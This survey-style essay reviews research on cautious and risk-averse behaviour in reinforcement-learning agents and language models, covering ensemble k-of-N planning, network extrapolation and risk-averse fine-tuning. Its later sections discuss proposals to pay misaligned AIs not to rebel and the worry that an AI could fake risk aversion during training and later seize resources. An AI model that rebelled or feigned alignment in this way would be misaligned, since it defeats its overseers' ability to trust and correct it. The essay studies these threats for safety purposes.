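It is less clear that this is ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense. An agent with a single belief, under which it expects every unfamiliar marble to pay −1, would behave the same way. Swapping the winning and losing colours, as in Ellsberg's example with the two boxes of marbles, would distinguish these explanations, but none of Grau-Moya and colleagues' five experiments does this. The top policy also maximised average reward over tasks in which disagreement did predict losses, so it may have been close to Bayes-optimal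 given its experience and the little it could see.

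## Experiments on caution in unfamiliar situations

Grau-Moya and colleagues' agents learned in training whether to treat disagreement in an ensemble as a warning or an opportunity. A designer can instead make the agent always treat disagreement as a reason for caution, and leave it to find out which actions are cautious. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The agents trained in familiar situations and then acted in new ones without rewards or further learning.

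### Planning against the worst of a few sampled models

An ordinary agent trains one network to predict the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In an unfamiliar situation, networks that fit the training data equally well may make very different predictions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks with different starting weights and treated them as samples from the agent's belief about the rewards.

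The agent plans with the k-of-N measure, which Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling introduced in 2012. To score a policy $\pi$, draw $N$ models from the belief, sort the policy's values under them from lowest to highest, and average the first $k$. The score is the expected result over all possible draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{(i)}(\pi)\Big], \qquad v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$$

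With $k = N$ this is the ordinary average. If $N$ grows while $k/N$ stays fixed, the measure approaches CVaR at the level $k/N$.

The algorithm, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, improves a policy step by step:

1. Draw $N$ networks from the ensemble and find the $k$ under which the current policy does worst.
2. Average the rewards that these $k$ networks predict.
3. For each action, add to a running total how much more it would have earned than the current policy.
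4. Make the next policy choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. Return to the first step with new networks.

Suppose half of the networks predict a reward of 0.8 for answering "5" to a picture of a boot, the other half predict zero, and all of them predict 0.25 for asking for help. The average prediction for answering is 0.4, so a risk-neutral agent answers. A 1-of-10 agent asks for help, because the lowest of ten sampled predictions for answering is almost always zero. A 5-of-10 agent also asks, because it values answering at about 0.10.

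### Asking for help with unfamiliar pictures

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit. It can choose one of ten labels, for a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or ask for help, for a reward that is always 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, it sees pictures of clothing or letters. These pictures have no correct rewards, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues measured only how often each agent asked for help.

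Agents that each used one network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. Such an agent fails to ask if its network overestimates just one of the ten labels. The most robust agent, 1-of-20, asked on 29% of clothing pictures and 6% of letters when it planned for all the pictures together. When it planned for one picture at a time, it asked on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters.

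The difference arises because a network that predicts low rewards for boots may predict high ones for shirts. If the planner ranks networks by their total predicted reward over thousands of pictures, the network with the lowest total may not predict especially low rewards for any one picture. When planning for a single picture, the planner can pick the networks that predict the lowest rewards for that picture, much as a rectangular uncertainty set allows the worst case to be chosen separately in each state.

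When the 1-of-20 agent gave a letter a label instead of asking, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as o, s or z. (A passage in the appendix states the opposite, but the letter-by-letter results there agree with the main text.)

Caution reduced reward only slightly on familiar digits. According to the main text, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on under 2% of digits, but the appendix gives 2.83% when it planned for one digit at a time. It labelled 96.9% of digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for the risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent, so its average reward was about 0.976 instead of 0.994.

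Caution also depended on the payoff for help. When the payoff was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the share of familiar digits that the 1-of-20 agent labelled correctly fell from 98.8% to 92.4%, and the share it labelled wrongly fell from about 1.2% to almost zero. This was because it asked for help on almost all the digits it would otherwise have got wrong, and on many it would have got right.

### When no single action is always safe

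A designer could solve the first task with a program that detects unfamiliar pictures and then asks for help. The second task has no help action, so detecting an unfamiliar picture would not tell the agent what to do. The agent gains $a+1$ if it chooses label $a$ correctly and loses $(a+2)/9$ if it chooses it incorrectly. If all ten digits are equally likely, every label has an average reward of −0.1, but higher labels have larger possible gains and losses. With label 0 the agent gains 1 or loses 0.22, and with label 9 it gains 10 or loses 1.22.

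Mohammedalamen and colleagues treat choosing lower labels as caution. On pictures of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower labels on average than the less robust agents did. The differences were smaller on letters when the agents planned for all the pictures together, probably because many letters look like digits.

The third task adds a help action and a signal that shows whether help is available. Asking gives a reward of 0.05 if help is available and -1.22 if it isn't. When help was available, robust agents asked for it on unfamiliar pictures much more often than risk-neutral agents did. When it was unavailable, the robust agents never asked and chose low labels instead. They had therefore learned that the safe action depends on the situation.

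Caution reduced accuracy on familiar digits much more in this experiment. When planning for one digit at a time, the 1-of-20 agent labelled 84.1% correctly with help available and asked about another 10.4%. Without help, it labelled 88.5% correctly. The 10-of-10 agent labelled 99.3% correctly in both cases. Wrong low labels were penalised less than wrong high ones, so the 1-of-20 agent may have chosen a low label even when a higher one was more likely to be right.

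### Testing whether the caution was learned

Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the digits to test whether the agents had really learned to be cautious. They added noise to the rewards so that a network needed several examples to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward.

With 1% of the data, they report, making the agent more robust no longer made it more cautious about unfamiliar pictures. They attribute this to the networks having too little data to agree on the value of asking for help. If some networks predict a low reward for asking for help on a picture of a boot, a planner that guards against the networks' worst predictions has no clear reason to ask. With 10% of the data, making the agent more robust again made it more cautious, and the link was even stronger than with all the data.

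The results in the appendix are less clear-cut. With 1% of the data, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on roughly 20% to 30% of the pictures of most letters when it planned for one at a time, while the single-network agents asked on about 10%. With 10% of the data, it asked on 70% to 90%. Robustness also still affected how often agents asked about familiar digits:

| Share of digits used in training | 1-of-20 | 1-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 10-of-10 |
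|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.80% | 4.49% | 1.61% | 0.29% |
| 10% | 9.08% | 6.61% | 1.16% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 2.47% | 1.52% | 0.36% | 0.02% |

Even 600 digits were enough for the networks to learn that help is reliable for digits. But to be cautious about unfamiliar pictures, they also needed to expect reliable help with clothing and letters, and they had not learned to do so.

One stated aim of the paper is to show that caution increases with training. Caution increased as the networks were given between 1% and 10% of the data, but then decreased. The amount of training also differed. The networks with the least data trained for 10,000 passes, or about 100,000 weight updates, and those with the most trained for 100 passes, or about 12,000 updates. The experiment shows that the agent's caution depends on what its networks have learned, but it does not establish how much data they need.

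### Driving with obstacles on the road

The last task requires planning ahead. A car on a two-lane road gains a reward of 1 for each square it moves forward. It loses 2 for each off-road square and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It can move three squares per step but sees only two squares ahead. Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training, but also on it in the test.

More robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, while the risk-neutral agents almost always drove at full speed. Training never showed the penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road. Some networks generalized the penalty from collisions beside the road to these obstacles, and others did not. The risk-neutral agents acted on the networks' average prediction, which favoured speed, while the robust agents gave more weight to the networks that predicted a penalty.

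Mohammedalamen and colleagues had to extend the k-of-N algorithm to this task because the drive has no final step. They prove that, with probability $1-p$, the best policy found in $T$ iterations falls short of the best possible k-of-N value by at most

$$\frac{2U\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + 4U\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/p)}{T}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $U$ the largest possible reward or penalty, with returns scaled to stay between $-U$ and $U$. In the driving task there were five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 iterations, so the first term alone is about 45$U$. No policy can fall short by more than 2$U$, so the bound guarantees nothing here, and it would take about 20 million iterations to bring the first term down to 0.1$U$. The theorem also covers the best policy of the run or one picked at random, while the experiments used the last one. In practice the policies'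 values levelled off well within 100 iterations.

### What the designers supplied

The agents learned from data that help is reliable, that it is worth asking for only when it is available, and that collisions are bad. Their preference for reliable actions came from the designers' choice of $k$ and $N$, not from the data, and the same networks with $k = N$ produced a risk-neutral agent. The designers also chose whether the agent would plan for one picture at a time, which for clothing made the difference between asking for help 29% and 89% of the time.

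The method also depends on which predictions the networks agree on. In the preprint of *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain why the networks would agree on the reward for help. That reward is constant, so a network can predict it without using the picture. If training favours small weights, the weights leading to this prediction shrink towards zero, and a single added constant makes the prediction 0.25 for every picture, familiar or not. The researchers acknowledge that robust planning leads to caution only if the belief is uncertain about the right actions.

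This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments test it. Weight decay is the usual way to favour small weights, but the digit networks were trained without it, so any such preference must have come from gradient descent itself. The explanation also covers only actions with a constant reward. A safe action whose reward varied in a complicated way might cause as much disagreement as a dangerous one.

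In the driving task, the designers gave the agent an accurate model of how cars and obstacles move, including the new obstacles on the road, so the agent was uncertain only about the rewards. A real person driving on snow for the first time would also not know how far the car will skid. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call known transitions a strong assumption, and expect that without it the agent would have to plan over its whole history. Their program also stores a separate entry for every state, which limits it to small tasks.

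### Networks that fall back on an average

A single network can also produce caution in unfamiliar situations, depending on how it extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move towards one constant, which is close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a network that predicts rewards, that best prediction is each action's average reward in training.

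They found this pattern in eight datasets of images and text. Networks that predicted both an average and a spread gave a larger spread for unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. In their explanation, training tunes each layer to respond to the few combinations of features that matter for familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these combinations poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds, which together approximate the best constant prediction.

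Kang and colleagues used a network's tendency to predict averages for unfamiliar inputs to make an agent cautious without an ensemble or a risk measure. The agent could label a picture, for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. With ten equally common labels, each label's average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. If the network predicts these averages for an unfamiliar picture, the agent abstains, because 0 is higher than −3.5. On four datasets, agents that predicted rewards abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, and they received more reward than ordinary classifiers. The classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in their training data.

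By the same reasoning, single-network agents in the digit task should have asked for help with clothing pictures, because help earns a reward of 0.25 and each label earns only about 0.1 on average. They asked on fewer than 2% of those pictures. The rewards may explain much of the difference between the two tasks. Suppose a network starts out certain of a label, and its prediction then moves some fraction of the way towards the average reward. With a penalty of −4, abstaining becomes the better choice once the prediction has moved 22% of the way. In the digit task, asking for help becomes better only once it has moved 83% of the way. A moderate shift towards the average would therefore make an agent abstain in the first case but would not make one ask for help in the second.

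Some unfamiliar inputs do not produce this drift. Networks became more confident on images that Kang and colleagues had altered to fool them. When photographs contained speckled noise, the estimates of a network that predicted people's ages moved away from the average, perhaps because it treated the noise as wrinkles.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes two ways networks extrapolate. Some continue the last trend they learned, so their predictions grow without limit, while others settle on a constant. According to the paper, the constant is more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. It proves that if a network's attention weights become nearly constant for sufficiently unfamiliar rows, the network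 gives the same prediction for all of them.

This could also cause trouble for ensembles, because networks trained on the same data have the same best constant prediction. If they all predict it for unfamiliar inputs, they will agree most about the least familiar ones, and a k-of-N agent will have no disagreement to guard against. In the digit task the agent would still ask for help, because help has the best average in training, but it would take a dangerous action if that action had the best average instead.

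### A gardening robot that cannot see all its rewards

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) applied the k-of-N method to a robot that waters plants. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. It sees these rewards only in the left half of a room, so it trains a network to predict them in the right half.

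The robot watered properly everywhere when both halves had the same kind of plant. The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. Watering the cacti was harmful, but the robot never saw the penalty there. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different.

In the next experiment, the robot could see what happened when it watered cacti, but the right half also contained kinds of plants it had never encountered. Two robust agents planned with an ensemble of 500 reward networks. The table's first column gives the waterings per run for an agent with a single reward network, and the other columns give the robust agents' waterings as a multiple of that number.

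| Plant | Single network | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, rewards visible | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Familiar, rewards hidden | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New kind A | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New kind B | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New kind C | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

No agent watered the other two new kinds. Mohammedalamen and Bowling conclude that robust agents water new plants up to five times less while continuing to water familiar ones. But the single-network agent rarely watered any new kind except A, so this result depends mostly on A. The single-network agent's average of 4.01 for A is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

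The comparison also does not separate the effect of risk aversion from that of the planning method. The 1-of-10 agent watered kind A only slightly less than the 5-of-10 agent. Most of the reduction came with the switch from an ordinary learning algorithm with one network to the k-of-N algorithm with an ensemble. A risk-neutral 10-of-10 agent would have shown how much of the reduction was due to risk aversion, but the results do not include one.

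### How much is hidden in these tasks

Mohammedalamen and colleagues stress that the digit and driving agents see the full state, unlike the agent in a POMDP such as the tiger problem, which can listen before it opens a door. The unknown rewards still fit the definition of a hidden state that never changes. But the agent observes nothing about them after training, so it has no reason to investigate, and its caution is only risk aversion under a fixed belief. "Asking for help" is an action with a safe reward, and the agent learns nothing from it, whereas it could learn from a request to a mentor.

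The gardening robot sees an area centred on itself that covers the whole room only when it stands near the middle, so it can lose sight of plants that are drying out. In a separate experiment without risk aversion, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot check its reward for a step in exchange for a penalty of 0.2. An agent with a reward network learned to predict the rewards and soon stopped checking. An agent that treated every unseen reward as zero kept checking on every step, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 if it checked and nothing if it did not.

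*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the problem of hidden state. Its analogy is an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly until she knows how it handles. In each simulated environment, a hidden variable affected what the agent's actions did or which states were dangerous. This variable was the length of a pole to balance, the width of a car, the size of two balls in a robot hand, or which joint of a running robot was disabled. The agent first trained an ensemble of predictive networks in environments with different values of the variable, where failures did no lasting harm. The networks were not given the variable, so the spread of their predictions came to reflect what a new environment might be like.

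The agent then entered a new environment, usually outside the range it had trained on, and continued to train its networks there. A catastrophe ended the run. At each step, its planner simulated many possible outcomes of each plan and scored the plan in one of two cautious ways. The first averaged the worst half of the predicted rewards. The second took the average reward and subtracted a penalty based on how many networks predicted that a catastrophe was likely. The researchers set the fraction and the penalty by hand.

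The catastrophe penalty worked better than averaging the worst half of the rewards. With the widest car, twice as wide as any in training, only the agent with the penalty completed the turn. When the running robot had a disabled front foot, its best reward over ten runs was about 1,400 with the penalty, nearly 1,200 with the same kind of model and no caution, and 750 with averaging. In the ball task, the averaging agent also dropped balls of every size more often than the agent without caution. However, the penalty required extra work from its designers, who had to label catastrophic states during the first stage of training.

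Zhang and colleagues also ran identical networks with and without the catastrophe penalty. The car clipped the corner without the penalty, but slowed down and took a wider turn with it. Varied training had given both agents the same knowledge of what could go wrong, and only the penalty made one of them drive carefully. Like the cautious controller with an uncertain rudder, both agents learned about the hidden variable, the car's width, only from actions they took for other reasons.

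## Where the caution of language models comes from

Language models also act on incomplete information. A model that advises an investor cannot see next year's prices, and one that works as an agent sees only the files and web pages it has opened. Developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it to behave well as an assistant. Like the meta-trained agents, it could become cautious without a risk measure in its objective, and this could happen at either stage.

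### A side effect of tuning for good behaviour

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks, repeating each question 100 times. In one task, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it. The model loses its stake with probability 0.67 and wins two and a half times the stake with probability 0.33. The average gain is 15.5 cents per dollar staked, so a risk-neutral agent would stake everything. Some models did, while others staked little or nothing. Each model's attitude was fairly stable across tasks and amounts.

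Models with better safety ratings tended to take less risk. Many other differences between the models could explain that, so Ouyang and colleagues tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and repeated the tasks. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The added caution remained even when a prompt told the model to be risk-loving.

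*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on one small model, Mistral 7B. The model usually described itself as risk-neutral before tuning, but as risk-averse in 98% of its answers after tuning for all three values. The researchers also had it read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and score how much each company would invest. The mean score fell from 0.124 to 0.050 after tuning for harmlessness alone, and to 0.001 after tuning for all three values. Tuning for a single value made the scores better predictors of actual investment, but after tuning for all three, the scores alone no longer predicted it reliably.

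These results are good evidence that tuning for other purposes changes how models answer questions about risk, but weaker evidence that the tuned models weigh losses more heavily. A model that scores almost every company near zero may have stopped giving definite judgements. In the 2024 version, the bet also had an average gain of zero, so even a risk-neutral model had no reason to stake anything. The later bet is a better test because a model that declines it gives up money on average.

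### Low bids without a consistent attitude to risk

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested whether cautious answers come from a consistent way of judging risk. They used the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A prize of $2^n$ dollars has a probability of $1/2^n$, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play.

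Most of the 28 models did the same. With some randomness in their answers, 26 gave finite bids, and the median bid was $10. The researchers then changed the game in four ways. The table gives the models' most common response with randomness set to zero.

| Change to the game | Typical human response | Most common response of the models | Models out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | A bid below the expected prize of $21 | About $21 | 25 |
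| 100 plays with a budget of $10,000 | More than for a single play, but below $100 | $100, the most the budget allows | 15 |
| The player has $100 or $10,000 | A somewhat higher bid when richer | Nearly all the money | 13 |
| The player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | A bid that rises with pay | No consistent rise | 24 |

The 20-toss game is the most revealing because it never pays more than the original, so a consistent bidder, cautious or bold, should not offer more for it. With the random setting, at least 14 models bid $10 or less for the original game, and 26 bid about $21 for the shorter one. At least a dozen therefore offered roughly twice as much for the worse game, probably because it has a finite expected value that a model can calculate and report, and the original does not.

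Huang and colleagues compared three of Alibaba's Qwen models before and after tuning. Tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised five. But only 10 of 42 response patterns became more human-like, and 30 did not change. Tuning thus made the answers look more cautious but usually did not make them more consistent with one another.

The study has limits as a test of reasoning. The models had to answer with a single number, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in most cases. They also took the human patterns from earlier research instead of giving people the same questions. But the inconsistency between the two games doesn't depend on any comparison with humans.

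### Why train an AI to be risk-averse?

Some developers already tune language models to avoid rare bad outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) to improve a model's lowest-scoring answers. It also proposes a single model whose risk level a user can choose after training. Such methods train a model to avoid answers that its trainers would score low.

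In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for AIs that are risk-averse about resources under their own control, such as money and computing power. They worry that an AI might turn out to have goals its developers did not intend and consider rebelling. They propose paying such an AI to cooperate, which is affordable only if very large prizes are worth little more to it than modest ones.

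They recommend the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ is 0.01 in their examples. This is the exponential criterion from control theory, applied to wealth. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, the same as a sure $38, whereas a risk-neutral agent would value it at $50. The target agent therefore accepts a sure $39 instead of the gamble but refuses $37. It is not afraid of every risk, since it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

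Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, that it would get nothing if the rebellion failed, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an offer of about $394 would be enough for it to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand about 98% of what it hoped to seize.

More risk aversion is not always safer. An AI with a much higher risk-aversion parameter $\alpha$ would choose stealing $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it over cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. An exponential utility function is also practical for training because the right choice between two gambles does not depend on how much the AI already owns, so trainers can reward that choice without knowing the AI's wealth.

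### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, therefore trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on gambles with astronomically large ones. Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose the safer "Cooperate" option in about 2% of the largest gambles. The results after training depended on the method:

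| Training method | Safer option chosen at the largest stakes |
|---|---|
| Copying worked answers | 70% |
| Copying worked answers, some with tied options | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. But even with the best methods, the model chose a riskier option about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned caution is not yet reliable enough to be a failsafe.

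The stakes in the test were up to $10^{98}$ times those in training, but the test may have required less generalization than that suggests. Under the target utility, $1,000 is already worth 99.995% of the maximum, so all larger prizes are almost equally good. In one medium-stakes question, the first option gains $28,000 with probability 0.86 and loses $70,000 otherwise. The second gains $890,000 with probability 0.78 and loses $70,000 otherwise. The first is right because the loss is less likely. A model that had learned only to choose the option less likely to lose would get this question right however large the prizes became.

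### Training a character instead of a format

A model that copies worked answers may learn the format of the questions more than the attitude behind them. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this by describing the kind of agent they wanted. Their description, or constitution, includes the exponential utility function and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Training proceeded as follows:

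1. The model, acting as a student, responded to some of 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty, such as planning a budget or handling a technical failure.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its instructions, acted as the teacher. It calculated how likely it would have been to write each part of the student's response.
3. Training adjusted the student towards the teacher's probabilities, so that it would behave as if it had the constitution even when it did not.

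The training situations excluded the test's usual format, a menu of two options with numerical probabilities. The researchers compared the students with models trained directly on the benchmark's low-stakes questions. They used two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma, a Google model family, and trained twelve versions of each with different constitutions.

| | Qwen (9 and 27 billion parameters) | Gemma (12 and 31 billion parameters) |
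|---|---|---|
| Standard menus of gambles | Improved early, then levelled off below the teacher | Nearly matched the teacher |
| Decisions in new formats | Best students right 90% and 95% of the time; benchmark-trained models 46% to 57% | Benchmark-trained models did as well or better |
| Short-sighted choices | Increased | Increased |

The high Qwen scores come from the best of twelve students, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. But when a question listed no options and asked the benchmark-trained models to divide a budget freely, they often mistakenly answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble.

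The larger Gemma model had the opposite problem. It had learned to avoid risk but not how much to avoid, so on questions where the target agent would be nearly indifferent, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

Statements about what kind of agent the model is worked better than step-by-step procedures on all four models, and worked examples usually made the results worse. Caution carried over strongly to computing time in the Gemma models, but only weakly to lives saved and a user's money. The weak effect on a user's money may not be a failure, because the constitution called for caution only with the model's own resources.

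The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which appeared in all four models. This matters for the plan to pay AIs because Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for some work years later, once people can judge its quality. In their example, an offer worth $394 today has to rise to about $633 if the AI must wait five years and discounts the future at 10% a year. A more short-sighted AI would demand more, or might not care about the later payment at all.

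### Objections to paying for cooperation

In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that risk-averse AIs might wait to rebel until they were almost certain to succeed. Risk-neutral AIs might try earlier and fail, and a failed attempt would convince people of the danger far better than a confession an AI had made for payment. Thornley replied that relying on failed attempts requires running AIs with a real chance of success, perhaps above 1%. He also suggested a test that anyone could repeat, in which people give the AI money, promise that it will face no consequences, instruct it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeys. The critic still considered the evidence from deals weaker, but on balance preferred risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

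Another critic, Alex Mallen, objected that payment can buy only work whose quality people can measure, and research on AI safety is hard to check. Mallen also worried that risk aversion would conflict with good motives, since an AI trying to solve an important problem has to take some risks. Thornley proposed delayed bonuses to address the first objection. In response to the second, he compared the AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but can have contracts that reward them for taking risks with the fund's money.

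A harder problem is that the training may not work on the AIs it is meant for, because an AI with ambitious goals of its own could pretend to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such an AI might get through training and then rebel, but they hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it develops such goals. The experiments with Qwen and Gemma cannot settle whether this would happen, because the models chose between imaginary prizes and had no apparent reason to pretend.

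### What stated gambles leave out

Choices between stated gambles can show how a language model trades off known risks, but not whether it notices that it lacks information. The question gives every outcome and its probability, so the model has nothing to investigate and no need to form a belief about a hidden state. It is like telling the agent at the bridge that the chance of rot is 5% and removing the option to inspect.

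An AI considering rebellion would have to estimate its own chance of success, whether people would keep their promise, and whether the opportunity was a test. If it put the chance of success at 52% and the chance of payment at 51%, no offer would be large enough, because the target utility cannot exceed 1. Overconfidence could therefore make the offer fail even if the AI's risk aversion were exactly as intended.

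Some studies go partway towards testing this. Dhoot and colleagues replaced the probabilities in one test with words such as "likely". Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on gambles with stated odds and gambles described through past experience. The second kind requires the model to estimate the odds. A fuller test would also let the model pay for information and check whether it does so more often when it knows less.

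### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A developer can also add caution when a model answers, without retraining it. In a common method called best-of-N, a language model writes $N$ answers, a second network called a reward model scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score. As $N$ grows, the program is more likely to find an answer that the reward model scores too high.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the score of each answer $y$ to a question $x$:

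$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ is that model's internal activity at one layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $P$ is a smaller network trained to predict that activity for ordinary answers. $P$ predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so a large error is a sign that the score may be unreliable. The agents in the digit-image tests used disagreement among networks for the same purpose.

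The researchers had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question in three sets of reasoning problems. They trained $P$ only on questions from the first set, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct choices from 512 answers.

| Rule for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
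| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the score | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers before its accuracy fell, so the penalty prevented the decline and raised accuracy slightly above that peak. But the last row shows that most of the benefit came from choosing ordinary-looking answers. On the other two sets, the program did better when it ignored the reward model. The method therefore protects against strange answers that score too well, but not against wrong answers that look ordinary, and it can reject correct answers that look unusual.

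### Learning safe behaviour for new tasks

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents learn from teachers that avoid or cope with dangers while performing a task and from teachers that ignore the dangers. In one experiment, a network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different places. In another, a small Llama model learned from GPT-5.2 how to carry out office tasks in customer-management software. The safe version of this teacher warned the user about problems such as invalid email addresses.

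The table gives the average difference between what the student and the teacher did. The two experiments use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within the same experiment.

| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignoring safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, resisting disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
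| Office tasks, ignoring safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Office tasks, following safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The language model learned to copy the ordinary teacher and the safe teacher about equally well on its training tasks. On new tasks, it copied the ordinary teacher almost as accurately, but its error in copying the safe teacher rose by more than half. These figures measure imitation rather than accidents, and they do not cover agents that learn safety by trial and error.

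Slutzky and colleagues argue that safety itself is part of the cause. If a quadcopter's destination moves slightly, the direct route also moves only slightly, but the safe route may switch to the other side of a forbidden area. They prove a version of this for linear systems with quadratic costs, where, under certain conditions, the best H-infinity controller can change far more sharply from task to task than the best ordinary controller. Their bound is too weak to establish a difference for some systems, although they consistently found a difference in simulations.

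Risk aversion about money may have carried over to enormous stakes as well as it did because the same short formula gives the cautious choice between any two stated gambles, whatever the sums. In a flight or an office task, the cautious action depends on the details, so an agent that has learned it for one task may have to learn it again for the next.
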